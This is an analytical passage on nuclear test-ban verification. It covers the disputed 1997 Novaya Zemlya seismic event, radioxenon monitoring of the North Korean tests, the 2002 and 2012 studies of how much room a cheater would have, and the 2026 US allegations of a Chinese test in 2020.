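American officials were slow to withdraw the accusation. In late September, about three weeks after the Air Force study, an official at the Defense Special Weapons Agency still called the event "unresolved". On 4 November the CIA published the conclusions of a panel of four outside experts, including the physicist Sidney Drell. The panel agreed that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments at Novaya Zemlya in mid-August, but concluded that the seismic event was not nuclear and almost certainly had nothing to do with those experiments. It would not say whether the event was an earthquake or an explosion (Arms Control Association, *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion*, 1997).

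Sykes had said on 20 October that experts in the United States, Britain, Norway and Canada had reached a strong consensus that the event was an earthquake. He overstated the agreement. In 1998 Ringdal's team at NORSAR and colleagues at a Russian institute on the Kola Peninsula wrote that they disagreed with this identification and considered the source unresolved, though they also saw no seismological evidence for an explosion.

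In 2002 Schweitzer, a co-author of the 1998 paper, and Kennett supplied the missing evidence, the event's depth. They could determine it only by using both the P-wave and the S-wave at Amderma, the nearest station. Their best estimate was 18 km, with a standard error of 5 km, and they concluded that the event could not have been shallower than 10 km. The error is a little too large to support so firm a limit, but the estimate still makes a source at the seabed very unlikely. They also found no bubble pulse, the repeating signal from the gas bubble of an underwater explosion as it expands and contracts. In *The seismic disturbance on 1986 August 1 near Novaya Zemlya*, Marshall, Stewart and Lilwall had found a similar depth, 24 km, for the earlier earthquake. Together, the depth, the second event and the P/S ratios leave little reason to doubt that the 1997 event was an earthquake.

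### The cost of false alarms

Sykes listed five small earthquakes on or near Novaya Zemlya since 1986 and complained that American defence officials had treated nearly all of them as suspicious. *The Washington Times* had also reported the smallest, a magnitude 2.4 earthquake in January 1996, as a suspected test. That earthquake was more than 200 km from the test site and occurred in midwinter, when the Soviet Union had never tested there. Sykes warned that the United States risked "crying wolf too many times" and would need its credibility if a real violation occurred.

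Earthquakes will sometimes coincide with activity at any test site that a country keeps in use. With five earthquakes in 11 years, one would coincide with visible work at this site about once in nine years if crews worked there for three months of each year. On 12 September 1997 a magnitude 4 earthquake struck the Nevada Test Site, and Sykes reports that the United States was preparing a subcritical experiment there at the time. Analysts therefore have to establish where a seismic event occurred before they connect it with activity seen by satellite at a test site.

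Open data made it possible to correct the mistake. Anyone could obtain KEV's recordings, and Richards and Kim counted more than 10,000 other seismographic stations worldwide that might help in such cases. The Air Force centre, however, had released data from only three American IMS stations, and US officials withdrew the data centre director's permission to present its analysis at a conference on 25 September. Secrecy also makes an accusation harder to prove. The National Research Council considers America's own monitoring system superior to the IMS but notes that, because it is classified, its use in diplomacy may be limited.

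Better calibration would have shortened the argument over the event. Ringdal wanted a calibration shot in the Kara Sea, and Sykes proposed announced shots of 20 to 50 tons at the American, Russian and Chinese test sites, with foreign observers present. Sykes also suggested seismic stations at or near each site, with data shared almost immediately, and asked states to consider halting subcritical experiments. *Seismic Location Calibration for the Barents Region* (Kremenetskaya, 1999) tested a regional model of wave speeds on events with known positions and found that it could locate them significantly better.

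### The argument in Washington

The accusation came just before President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate on 23 September 1997. On 30 August, *The Washington Times* reported that the suspected test raised new questions about whether anyone could verify the treaty. A Russian Foreign Ministry spokesman linked the charges to the ratification debate, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Nuclear Test on Novaya Zemlya*. Sykes believed that officials had leaked the story to discredit verification, but he inferred this from the timing and their past opposition to a test ban. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fallout From a Nuclear Nonevent*, a seismologist asked that the controversy not cloud the Senate's debate.

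Supporters of the treaty used the same event to argue that verification worked. Richards and Kim took it as proof that seismologists could monitor the Russian test site down to magnitude 3, which they equated with a coupled explosion of about 50 tons or a fully decoupled one of a few kilotons. Ringdal thought it showed how hard it was to locate and classify an event of magnitude 3.5, even in a well-studied region. Richards and Kim had a good case on detection and location, but their identification relied heavily on the event being at sea. If an earthquake of the same size had occurred under the test site, analysts would have had only the disputed P/S ratio and any evidence of its depth.

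The Senate did not vote on the treaty until October 1999, and by then newer suspicions had arisen. The Federation of American Scientists (2000) describes a *Washington Post* report from that month as one of the articles most damaging to ratification. The report said that the CIA could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance, and that Russia might have carried out two nuclear explosions at Novaya Zemlya in September 1999.

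## Radioactive traces, and the North Korean tests of 2006 to 2017

Seismometers alone could not settle suspicions like those of September 1999. As *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) points out, a state could in theory pass off a small test as a conventional explosion if no detectable radioactive gas escaped. Detecting the gas is evidence of fission, which no chemical explosion produces.

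### Why xenon escapes when particles do not

Fission splits heavy atoms such as uranium into lighter ones, many of them radioactive. In an underground test, most of these lighter atoms end up in rock that the bomb melts, which then collects and hardens at the bottom of the cavity. Xenon, one of the fission products, is a noble gas that hardly reacts with anything, so it can pass through cracks and pores that trap the others. Neutrons from the bomb also turn calcium in the rock into argon-37, another radioactive noble gas.

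Monitors look for four isotopes (forms) of xenon, which decay at different rates. Half of the xenon-135 decays in 9 hours, half of the xenon-133m in 2 days, half of the xenon-133 in 5 days and half of the xenon-131m in 12 days. Analysts can therefore estimate the age of the gas from the proportions. If no new xenon forms, the ratio of xenon-133 to xenon-131m halves about every nine days.

The proportions of xenon isotopes also help to distinguish a bomb from a reactor. An explosion makes all its isotopes at once, so fresh xenon is rich in the short-lived ones. A reactor runs for months, and the longer-lived isotopes build up while the others decay. Plants that make medical isotopes are harder to distinguish from a bomb because they irradiate uranium for only a few days, so their xenon looks more like a bomb's. Analysts rank radionuclide samples from the IMS on a scale of 1 to 5, and the National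 Research Council reports that a few samples a year reach level 5 because of such sources.

### From an air sample to a place

A particle station pumps air through a filter and measures the gamma rays from the particles it catches. A xenon station separates the gas from the air and counts its decays. The Council puts the detection limit of IMS xenon stations at 0.1 to 0.2 millibecquerels per cubic metre (one becquerel is one decay per second). At 0.15 millibecquerels, a cubic metre of air contains about 100 atoms of xenon-133.

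To find the source, analysts run a weather model backwards to work out where the air could have come from. Stations that detected nothing help exclude some places. The result is only a rough area, which they compare with the locations of seismic events. A plume usually holds together for a week or two and can pass between stations, so the United States also sends aircraft to collect samples along its predicted path.

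According to a CTBTO calculation cited by the National Research Council, 39 xenon stations would have an average 88 percent chance of detecting a 1 kt underground test within 14 days. That figure applies to a badly contained test, because the calculation assumes that 10 percent of the xenon escapes promptly. The Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) put the release from a well-contained test at 0.1 percent of the gas at most, and gave figures as high as 10 percent only for bombs buried too close to the surface, at less than about 70 m for 1 kt.

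### How the gas gets out

The Office of Technology Assessment explains in *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989) how the rock seals itself after a coupled explosion. The growing cavity pushes the rock outward. When the pressure drops, the rock springs back and squeezes around the cavity, which closes cracks. When the cavity collapses, cold rubble condenses the steam that might otherwise drive gas to the surface. Containment also depends on depth. American testers buried BLANCA, a 19 kt shot in 1958, according to a formula based on RAINIER, and it broke through to the surface. They later adopted a depth of 400 feet (122 m) times the cube root of the yield in kilotons, with a minimum of 600 feet (183 m).

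Gas can still escape in several ways:

- Venting is a sudden release under pressure. In the BANEBERRY test of 18 December 1970, a cloud of gas and dust rose to 8,000 feet (2,400 m), and instruments detected its particles in Canada.
- Seepage is slow. When the air pressure above ground falls, it draws gas up through pores and cracks, often days or weeks after the test.
- Work at the site can release gas. Crews drill into the hardened melt for samples that show how the bomb performed, or ventilate a tunnel to recover their equipment.

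Rock type affects how much gas escapes. Dubasov (2019), in *Noble Gases Release After Underground Nuclear Explosions*, lists the rock's moisture, carbonates and organic matter among the main influences on Soviet releases, along with depth and the quality of the plug. Simulations in *The characteristic release of noble gases from an underground nuclear explosion* showed that in very permeable rock, a small rise in permeability could increase seepage tenfold or more. Smaller simulated explosions generally produced stronger signals in the air, because testers bury smaller bombs at shallower depths, and some were detectable more than 1,000 km downwind. Keeping the yield low to avoid seismic detection can therefore make a test's gas easier to detect, though a state could bury the bomb deeper than usual to reduce that risk.

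### American and Soviet leaks

The National Research Council counts 723 American underground tests between 1961 and 1992. Containment failed in 105 of them, and another 287 released radioactivity during work at the site. Off-site instruments detected noble gases from about half of all Soviet tests. The Council derives a rule of thumb from these figures: xenon may be detectable off site after at least half of all tests near 1 kt or larger, even when experienced testers carry them out.

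The American record after BANEBERRY gives this rule little support. The United States suspended testing for several months and tightened its procedures, and the Office of Technology Assessment counts only four containment failures in the more than 200 tests that followed. Releases from 1971 to 1988 totaled 54,000 curies (a curie is 37 billion decays per second), compared with 6.7 million from BANEBERRY alone. The Council replies that American testers did not count gas that appeared after the first 24 hours as a failure, and that their instruments were less sensitive than today's. Both points are fair, and they mean that the true failure rate was higher than the official one, but they do not establish a rate of 50 percent.

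Soviet testers also had less reason to prevent leaks. The 1963 treaty forbids underground tests that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders. Moscow interpreted "debris" as particles only, while Washington included gases. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that the United States detected debris from a Soviet test in January 1965 and complained repeatedly about later ones. In December 1971 an American official counted six Soviet ventings in the previous year. Moscow usually denied them, and the two governments came to an unspoken "gentlemen's agreement" not to publicise each other's leaks.

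### Whether a muffled test leaks more

Decoupling weakens the seismic signal, but a muffled test makes as much xenon as a coupled one of the same yield.

The National Research Council considers a decoupled test far more likely to leak than a coupled one. The explosion melts little or no rock to trap the fission products, and methods developed to contain coupled explosions are largely irrelevant. Hot gas presses directly on the cavity wall, and if the wall is hard rock, its cracks do not heal. The long rooms that Leith proposed for granite have well over 50% more wall area than a sphere of the same volume, so they would cross more cracks.

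The opposite argument is strongest for salt, because cracks in salt close. In a fully decoupled test, the gas pressure is also too low to open new ones. The pressure drops further as the gas cools, unless the heat has produced gases that do not condense. The Office of Technology Assessment suspected that one such gas, carbon dioxide from carbonate rock, caused a leak in 1971. Pure salt contains little carbonate, but the layers between salt beds may contain a lot.

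There is hardly any direct evidence. After the MILL YARD test, whose muffling researchers still dispute, crews released 5.9 curies when they purged the tunnel. Releases from the ten tunnels purged between 1971 and 1988 ranged from 0.005 to 36,000 curies, which puts MILL YARD near the middle on a logarithmic scale. The gas had escaped past the first of the tunnel's barriers, but the crew released it into the air on purpose, so the figure is weak evidence of what would have leaked from a sealed site.

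Leaks are probably a smaller risk than the Council implies for a state testing in a good salt dome, and a larger one for a state testing in hard rock. Any state that wanted to muffle a test at Lop Nor, Novaya Zemlya or the North Korean site would be testing in hard rock.

### North Korea's six tests

North Korea is the only country known to have tested nuclear weapons since the IMS began operating. *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (Kitov, Bobrov and Rozhkov, 2021) gives each test's magnitude and the number of stations that contributed to it. The last column adds the xenon that monitors have publicly linked to the test.

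| Date | mb | Seismic stations | Xenon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.08 | 16 | Yellowknife, Canada, about two weeks later |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.51 | 45 | None |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.92 | 66 | Takasaki, Japan, and Ussuriysk, Russia, after eight weeks |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.81 | 63 | None firmly linked |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.09 | 74 | None firmly linked |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.07 | 90 | Traces in South Korea within days |

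The 2006 test was the smallest but left the clearest early radioactive trace. Its magnitude of 4.08 corresponds to about 0.4 kt under the Council's conversion for rock that carries P-waves well, and its xenon reached a station more than 7,000 km away. Stations detected no radioactive trace of the larger 2009 test. Discover's *The Mystery of the Missing Xenon* raised the possibility that North Korea had faked the test with chemical explosives. Few scientists believed this, because the country would have had to move thousands of tonnes of explosive unnoticed and fire it all at once. Tibor Tóth, then head of the CTBTO, thought that North Korea might have tried to contain the gas and also been lucky, since melting and collapsing rock sometimes seals a cavity.

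After the 2013 test, the stations found nothing for weeks. Ringbom, Axelsson and colleagues (2014), in *Radioxenon detections in the CTBT International Monitoring System*, analysed xenon collected at Takasaki on 7 and 8 April and at Ussuriysk on 12 and 13 April. By 8 April, 55 days after the test, only about one in 1,400 of the original xenon-133 atoms remained, compared with one in 25 of the xenon-131m. The xenon-135 had all decayed. The ratio of the two surviving isotopes still showed that the fission had happened more than 50 days earlier, and wind models showed that the xenon could have come from the test site.

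A CTBTO expert quoted in North Korea Tech's *Possible evidence of DPRK's February nuclear test detected* initially said that a reactor or other nuclear activity could also explain the gas. Ringbom and colleagues thought the test was the likely source, but they needed more than one release to explain all the measurements and could not tell what fissile material the bomb had used. The CTBTO (2013) reported lower levels at Ussuriysk, about 400 km from the test site, than at Takasaki, about 1,000 km away, so the wind mattered more than the distance.

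Ringbom and colleagues estimated that each release contained 7 × 10¹¹ becquerels of xenon-131m, or about 19 curies. That is roughly three times what the crews released at MILL YARD, but less than the average of 51 curies for the 108 American tests from 1970 to 1988 that released radioactivity during drilling and similar work, though those figures cover a different mix of isotopes. A state that drills for samples after a secret test could therefore reveal it. The state can avoid this by leaving the site sealed until the xenon has decayed, but then it learns less about its bomb.

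Monitors linked xenon to three of the six tests, which happens to match the Council's rule of thumb. But the 2013 gas escaped seven weeks after the test, and South Korea's own detectors picked up the 2017 traces. Without the late release in 2013, the IMS would have a firm detection for only one test. North Korea also announced the tests, and the explosions were coupled, so they are a poor guide to how well a secretive tester could contain the gas.

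### The xenon of May 2010

In one disputed case, monitors found xenon although North Korea had not announced a test. Between 13 and 23 May 2010, four stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia detected xenon or its decay products in air that had passed over North Korea a few days earlier. De Geer argued in *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010* that the measurements were consistent with a small test on 11 May, although nobody had detected a seismic signal from it.

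Chinese seismologists later reported a tiny seismic event near the test site at about midnight on 11 May, Greenwich time. In an article for 38 North (2015), De Geer wrote that this time fitted the xenon data even better than his own estimate. The wind models worked only if the gas had escaped about 30 hours after the explosion, which he thought could mean that workers had ventilated the tunnel before going back in. American seismologists then compared the event's P-waves and S-waves and concluded that it was probably an earthquake. The xenon remains unexplained, but the case for a test is weak without a convincing seismic signal.

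### Newer detectors, and what an empty sample means

The main advantage of newer xenon systems is speed. They need about six hours for a sample, while older ones take 12 or 24, so they can measure a narrow plume before cleaner air dilutes the sample, and they are more likely to catch short-lived isotopes. *Antineutrino Detectors Remain Impractical for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (2020) gives a detection limit of 0.15 millibecquerels per cubic metre for Xenon International, an American design, which is still within the range that the Council gave for IMS stations in 2012.

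Moving a detector closer helps much more. The same paper calculates that, with average dilution, a xenon detector 50 km from a 1 kt test could detect a leak of 1.5 billionths of the xenon. The testing state would have to allow the detector.

Finding no xenon is only weak evidence that there was no test. Suppose that half of all tests leak enough gas and that the network detects 88 percent of those leaks. It would then miss 56 percent of tests, so finding no xenon should cut the odds of a test by a little less than half. Under the 1997 estimates for a well-contained test, it should hardly change the odds. The lack of published radionuclide evidence therefore does not settle whether China carried out a test in 2020, as alleged.

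The value of an empty sample as evidence also depends on when the gas would have escaped. Kitov and colleagues found small seismic events near the North Korean site after the tests of 2013 and January 2016, and attributed the largest to rock collapsing above the cavities. They inferred that the collapse had not reached the surface because no station detected radioactivity. That inference is reasonable for an event on 19 February 2016, 44 days after a test, but much weaker for the events of 25 May 2014, 467 days after the 2013 test, because even the xenon-131m had by then decayed through 39 half-lives.

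Inspectors on the ground could look for argon-37, which has a half-life of 35 days. According to the National Research Council, it might in theory still seep out more than 300 days after a test. But the Council warned in 1997 that after a well-contained test, inspectors would have to take samples no farther from the explosion than two or three times its depth. For a bomb 200 m down, that is 400 to 600 m, so they would first need a very accurate seismic location. The CTBT allows such inspections only once it has entered into force.

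## How much room was left for a cheater: the assessments of 1999 to 2012

In October 1999, after hurried hearings and three days of debate, the US Senate rejected the CTBT. According to Corden, in an American Physical Society newsletter, critics questioned whether anyone could verify the treaty and what harm undetected cheating might do, and they doubted that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without testing. Paul Robinson, then director of Sandia National Laboratories, testified to the Senate that the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if it gave up all testing while others tested up to the limit of detection (quoted in Robinson, Foster and Scheber, *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, 2012).

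The Clinton administration responded with a review under General John Shalikashvili, who asked the National Academy of Sciences, the National Research Council's parent body, to study the technical questions.

### The studies of 2002 and 2012

The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) assessed monitoring first against testers who hide nothing and then against evaders. It judged each evasion scenario by whether a tester could carry it out despite all the kinds of monitoring, and whether the test would help develop weapons. Its main finding was that with a complete IMS, nobody could confidently hide an underground explosion larger than 1 or 2 kt.

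Physics Today's *NAS Finds No Flaws in Nuclear Treaty* (2002) reported the overall verdict that the main technical concerns were "all manageable". Robinson thought the committee looked like "a stacked deck", because its chairman had led the president's effort to promote the treaty. But its members included three former directors of US weapons laboratories, according to the Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*.

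The 2002 study includes evidence that supports both sides. After the Soviet Union broke up, seismologists searched the archives of stations in Central Asia and found 26 nuclear explosions at the Semipalatinsk test site that they had not recognised from distant recordings. Most were below 1 kt. Nearby stations could clearly detect much smaller tests than distant ones could, but the outside world had missed these 26 explosions for years, even at a site it was watching.

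The National Research Council updated the study in 2012 and again took only cavity decoupling and mine masking seriously, apart from tests too small to detect. Besides hiding a test in an earthquake or imitating one, it dismissed two other schemes:

- Filling the cavity with carbon to absorb the bomb's energy had failed in very small American tests decades earlier.
- Firing in the rubble of an earlier explosion reportedly weakened the signal about tenfold at Semipalatinsk. But monitors know where all the large rubble zones are, and rubble would probably let radioactive gas escape.

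The Council concluded that decoupling and mine masking were credible only for yields below a few kilotons worldwide, and only up to a few hundred tons at well-monitored places. Robinson welcomed "a few kilotons" as a significant change from 2002, but the change is small, and for much of the world the 2012 study is stricter. It found that even a fully decoupled test in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to stay below 1 kt to keep the risk of detection at 10 percent.

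### Detection thresholds by region

A network's detection threshold is usually the magnitude at which it has a 90 percent chance of detecting an event at enough stations to locate it. The table gives the Council's estimates of that threshold and of the magnitude at which the chance is 10 percent. Regional stations are those within about 1,600 km of the event.

| Stations and area | Magnitude, 90% / 10% chance | Coupled yield, 90% / 10% chance | Decoupled in salt, 10% chance | Decoupled in hard rock, 10% chance |
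|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional stations | 2.8 / 2.2 | 20 / 6 tons | 0.4 kt | 0.1 to 0.2 kt |
| Distant stations: Asia, Europe, North Africa, North America | 3.4 / 3.0 | 90 / 35 tons | 2.5 kt | 0.7 to 1.4 kt |
| Distant stations: rest of the world | 3.8 / 3.4 | 220 / 90 tons | 6.2 kt | 1.8 to 3.6 kt |

The yields come from the magnitude rule with a slope of 1, which suits explosions too small to need deep burial. They apply where the rock carries P-waves well, as in North Korea, most of Russia and large parts of China. In Iran and much of Turkey, a test about 2.5 times as large could produce the same magnitude.

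The figures for salt assume a decoupling factor of 70, which nobody has achieved in a nuclear test larger than STERLING's 0.38 kt. With the factor of 15 seen at Azgir, the 2.5 kt in the second row would fall to about 0.5 kt. The Council warns against using the table to judge what a tester could really do.

Detection thresholds are lower at known test sites. At Novaya Zemlya, monitors have a 90 percent chance of detecting a coupled explosion of 5 to 15 tons. An evader who wanted a 90 percent chance of escaping detection would have to keep a coupled explosion to 2 to 5 tons, or one in a hard rock cavity to at most 200 tons.

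### The monitor's proof and the evader's confidence

In Asia, distant stations can detect 90 percent of coupled tests with a yield of 90 tons. A tester who wants a 90 percent chance of escaping detection has to keep the yield to 35 tons or less. A cautious cheater is therefore limited to smaller tests than the usual 90-ton threshold suggests.

The Council thinks that proving a detected explosion this small was nuclear would probably take radioactive debris or an on-site inspection. It expects inspectors to have a good chance of finding evidence of a test above 100 tons, but only if they have a precise location and the host country does not obstruct them. The treaty limits an inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, the area of a circle about 18 km in radius.

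So a monitor may often notice something without being able to prove a violation. How much this helps a cheater depends on how other governments would respond to a strong suspicion. The Council assumes that a tester would accept no more than a 10 percent risk of seismic detection. A government that expected detection to lead only to an inconclusive argument might accept a much higher risk.

### What an evader has to get right

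Seismic detection is only one of the evader's problems. An appendix to the 2012 study, written by the Council's seismologists, lists nine groups of questions that a state would have to answer before a decoupled test:

1. Does it have access to suitable rock, uniform over hundreds of metres, where it can build a cavity secretly?
2. If the rock is salt, can it obtain the water, dispose of the brine and count on a high decoupling factor?
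3. If the rock is hard, can it pay for the digging, hide the spoil and deal with cracks and groundwater?
4. Can it keep the cavity from collapsing and the ground above from sinking visibly?
5. Can it contain the radioactive gas, given how sensitive detectors have become?
6. Can it keep the seismic signal too small for present networks, and for better ones to come?
7. Is the site remote and secure, and will everyone involved keep quiet?
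8. Can it repeat the test as often as the weapon requires, measure the results with few cables and drill holes, and clean up before inspectors arrive?
9. If it uses a mine as cover, is there suitable rock beneath the mine?

An evader faces seven or eight of the nine, because a cavity is in either salt or hard rock and the mine is optional. Failing at any one of them could expose the test.

Suppose that a tester has to pass four hurdles: dig the cavity unnoticed, muffle the explosion, contain the gas and keep the staff quiet. If the chance of passing each is 0.8 and the hurdles are independent, the chance of passing all four is

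0.8⁴ = 0.41

and the chance of doing so in five tests running is

0.41⁵ = 0.01

A tester with good odds at every step would therefore probably fail on the first test and almost certainly fail at least once in a series of five. The Council makes the same argument for seismic detection alone. A tester with a 90 percent chance of escaping detection each time has an 81 percent chance of escaping it in two tests and a 73 percent chance in three.

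These calculations assume that the hurdles are independent, but in practice the same factors affect several of them. A state with good engineers, for example, is more likely both to build a sound cavity and to seal it. Suppose that two thirds of would-be cheaters are skilled and have a 0.95 chance at each hurdle, while the rest have a 0.5 chance. The average chance at each hurdle is still 0.8, but the chance that an unknown cheater passes all four rises to 0.56. The chance of passing all four in each of five tests is 0.24, about twenty times the estimate that assumes independence.

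An evader may also have to clear some hurdles only once. If the same cavity and the same group of people serve for all five tests, and only the muffling and the containment can fail in each test, the chance of success is 0.8² × (0.8²)⁵, or about 0.07. The Council's 73 percent has a similar weakness, because three tests in the same cavity would have much the same decoupling factor.

Other links between the hurdles work against the evader. A faint seismic event might mean nothing by itself, but it could lead analysts to order satellite images or an air-sampling flight. The bomb may also yield more than planned, which is hard to rule out when the test is meant to find out how well the bomb works. The explosion would then be too large for the cavity, which would strengthen the seismic signal and make a leak more likely.

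The multiplication is therefore a good reason to doubt that a state could hide a long series of tests, but 0.01 is not a real estimate of its chances, because nobody has measured the chance of clearing any of these hurdles. The argument is also much weaker for a single test, and one test can be enough. The Council's examples are a nuclear power confirming that it has fixed a fault in a warhead, and a newcomer checking its first implosion bomb, as the United States did with its Trinity test in 1945.

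### What a hidden test would teach

How useful a small test is depends on what the state already knows. The table below summarizes the Council's assessment, which assumes that anything a state can learn at lower yields it can also learn at higher ones. A boosted weapon uses a little fusion fuel to increase its fission yield. A thermonuclear weapon uses a fission bomb to set off a second stage. A weapon is one-point safe if it gives almost no nuclear yield when its explosive goes off by accident at a single point.

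| Yield | Chance of hiding it | State with little experience | Experienced state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 ton | Good | Practice with weapons physics | Safety checks, some stockpile problems |
| 1 to 100 tons | Depends strongly on the place | Safety checks, unboosted designs | Low-yield weapons |
| 100 tons to 1 kt | Poor without evasion, better with it | Better implosion designs | Proof tests of compact weapons up to 1 kt |
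| 1 to 10 kt | Poor even with evasion | First steps to boosted weapons | Low-yield boosted weapons, some thermonuclear ones |
| Above 10 kt | None | Eventually boosted and thermonuclear weapons | New strategic weapons |

The tests that are easiest to hide are therefore most useful to states that already have tested designs. A state new to nuclear weapons can build a simple, bulky fission bomb without a nuclear test, as the United States did with the bomb it dropped on Hiroshima. It would need tests of several kilotons to trust a modern thermonuclear weapon, and monitors would probably detect them. The Council expects that Russia and China would also need several tests of that size before they could deploy a strategic weapon outside the range of their old designs.

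The smallest tests are the hardest to detect. In a hydronuclear test, the chain reaction releases less energy than the chemical explosive that starts it. A strong steel vessel can contain the whole experiment, and the Council knows of no remote method that would detect it. American laboratories carried out 46 such tests during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961 to solve safety problems, and the chain reaction in the largest released less energy than 5 grams of TNT. President Eisenhower did not count them as weapon tests. Soviet scientists carried out about 90, partly to study how plutonium and uranium behave under extreme pressure.

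The United States and Russia defined hydronuclear tests differently. The American limit was 2 kg of TNT equivalent and the Russian limit was 100 kg. Viktor Mikhailov, the Russian minister, classed anything below 1 ton as a laboratory experiment. The US State Department says that all five recognised nuclear powers accepted a ban on any nuclear yield. The Council thinks hydronuclear tests could help Russia maintain or modernise its weapons, but would be unlikely to give it new strategic ones.

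### The critics' case

L. Turnbull, the analyst who thought cavities could hide tests well above 1 kt, accepted a practical limit of about 10 kt. His best support is Leith's survey of industrial salt caverns. Nobody has tried a nuclear test in such a cavern, so there is no proof that the muffling would fail.

The Council's seismologists call tests of 1 to 10 kt decoupled by factors of 50 to 100 "not credible" for the countries that concern the United States. They cite the weak muffling at Azgir, the risk of leaks and collapse, and the tester's lack of experience with mined cavities.

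By the rule behind the table, a 5 kt test muffled by a factor of 70 in rock that carries P-waves well would have a magnitude of about 3.3. In Asia, distant stations might miss it, but regional ones would have a better than 90 percent chance of detecting it. Turnbull's case is therefore strongest where regional stations are sparse, and it holds only if the tester can fully decouple a test at a yield where nobody has done so.

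Robinson argued more broadly against the treaty at a Heritage Foundation event in April 2012, together with John Foster, a former director of the Livermore laboratory, and Thomas Scheber, a former Pentagon official. Robinson had reviewed the new study before publication and thought it much better than the first, but he objected that it discussed known test sites at length, when a cheater would choose somewhere remote and far from American sensors. He is right that the figure of 5 to 15 tons for Novaya Zemlya is a poor guide to the rest of Russia. But the finding that a cheater has to stay below 1 kt applies to whole continents, and a new site needs new roads, shafts and cables.

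The Council also relies on intelligence agencies to notice such work, but their record is mixed. In 1977 American intelligence did not notice apparent South African preparations for a test in the Kalahari desert until the Soviet Union pointed them out, according to the National Academy of Sciences.

Scheber's main objection was that detecting a suspected test is not the same as verifying it. Inspections can begin only after the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 named states, including North Korea. Even then, each inspection needs the approval of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council, and Scheber argued that a guilty state would obstruct the inspectors. The National Research Council had already conceded part of this by making its finding on inspections conditional on a precise location and no obstruction. But this is an odd reason to reject the treaty,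 since without the treaty there would be no right to inspect at all.

Robinson's argument about unequal restraint is harder to answer. He said that small secret tests let other countries prove their stored weapons still work, while the United States can only examine its own. The Council reports that American laboratory directors would rather spend the money on computer models and non-nuclear experiments than on hydronuclear tests. That answers him for the smallest tests, but in 1995 the laboratories had asked to conduct larger ones, still below 1 kt, to check the first stage of thermonuclear weapons. Robinson and colleagues do not give the yield, so it is impossible to say how easily another state could hide such a test.

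Much of the dispute is about what counts as harm. The Council looked for threats from hidden tests that the United States could meet only by testing again, and found none. Scheber replied that new low-yield weapons might frighten American allies even if they did not change the strategic balance. The Council agrees that such weapons could threaten allies, but points out that Russia could almost certainly build them from old designs without testing, so better monitoring would not prevent that threat.

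## The accusation against China and the new experiments, 2019 to 2026

Very small tests are the hardest to detect, and in 2019 the United States began to accuse Russia and China of conducting them. That year the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia was "probably" conducting low-yield tests, according to Rodgers and Bermudez in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. He also spoke of preparations for a low-yield test at Lop Nor, China's test site in Xinjiang, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), a bulletin from PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute.

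In August 2019 the State Department reported that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018". Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that the department did not say China had violated the CTBT. The phrase "tests or experiments" could include subcritical experiments, which the treaty allows.

The department's April 2025 report repeated an accusation that Russia had carried out supercritical tests, in which a chain reaction sustains itself. It did not mention such tests by China, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. Washington now alleges that China carried out a test almost five years before that report. Secrecy may explain the omission, since a former official told CNN that the government had declassified its information about the test.

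### The speech in Geneva

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests. He gave one date, 22 June 2020, and said China had used decoupling to hide its tests from seismic monitors. The Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026) contains the full speech.

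DiNanno also said that China was preparing for tests "with designated yields in the hundreds of tons". He gave no yield for the 2020 test, but much of the later discussion assumed that this figure applied to it.

The United States had reasons of its own to make the claim. Its last arms control treaty with Russia had expired the day before, and DiNanno wanted a new one that included China. In October 2025 President Trump had ordered the Pentagon to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "outright lies" and a pretext for American testing, according to NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026). The timing supports China's complaint about motive but doesn't show what happened in 2020.

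### One explosion or two small events

Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the first technical details on 17 February. He said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 explosion at Lop Nor, 720 km away, and that there was "very little possibility" of any other explanation, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). He said the explosion occurred at 09:18 GMT.

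Six days later Yeaw told the Conference on Disarmament that the station was Makanchi, which belongs to the IMS. This time he spoke of a "probable explosion". Mukhatzhanova and Alvira report in *Nuclear Testing* that he considered the signal typical of a single explosion and inconsistent with mining or an earthquake.

The CTBTO's two statements on the event seem to conflict. On the day of DiNanno's speech, its head, Robert Floyd, said that the IMS had detected nothing on 22 June 2020 with the characteristics of a nuclear test, and that later analysis had not changed this finding. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a commentary from a Japanese research institute, compares this with his statement of 17 February, in which the CTBTO (2026) disclosed that its network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at 09:18.

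Both statements can be true. The CTBTO said it can identify tests of about 500 tonnes or more, and these events were far too small for it to assess their cause with confidence. Kitov also checked its reviewed bulletin for the surrounding area and did not find them. The first statement therefore meant that the CTBTO had no event it could call a nuclear test, which is weaker than a finding that no test took place.

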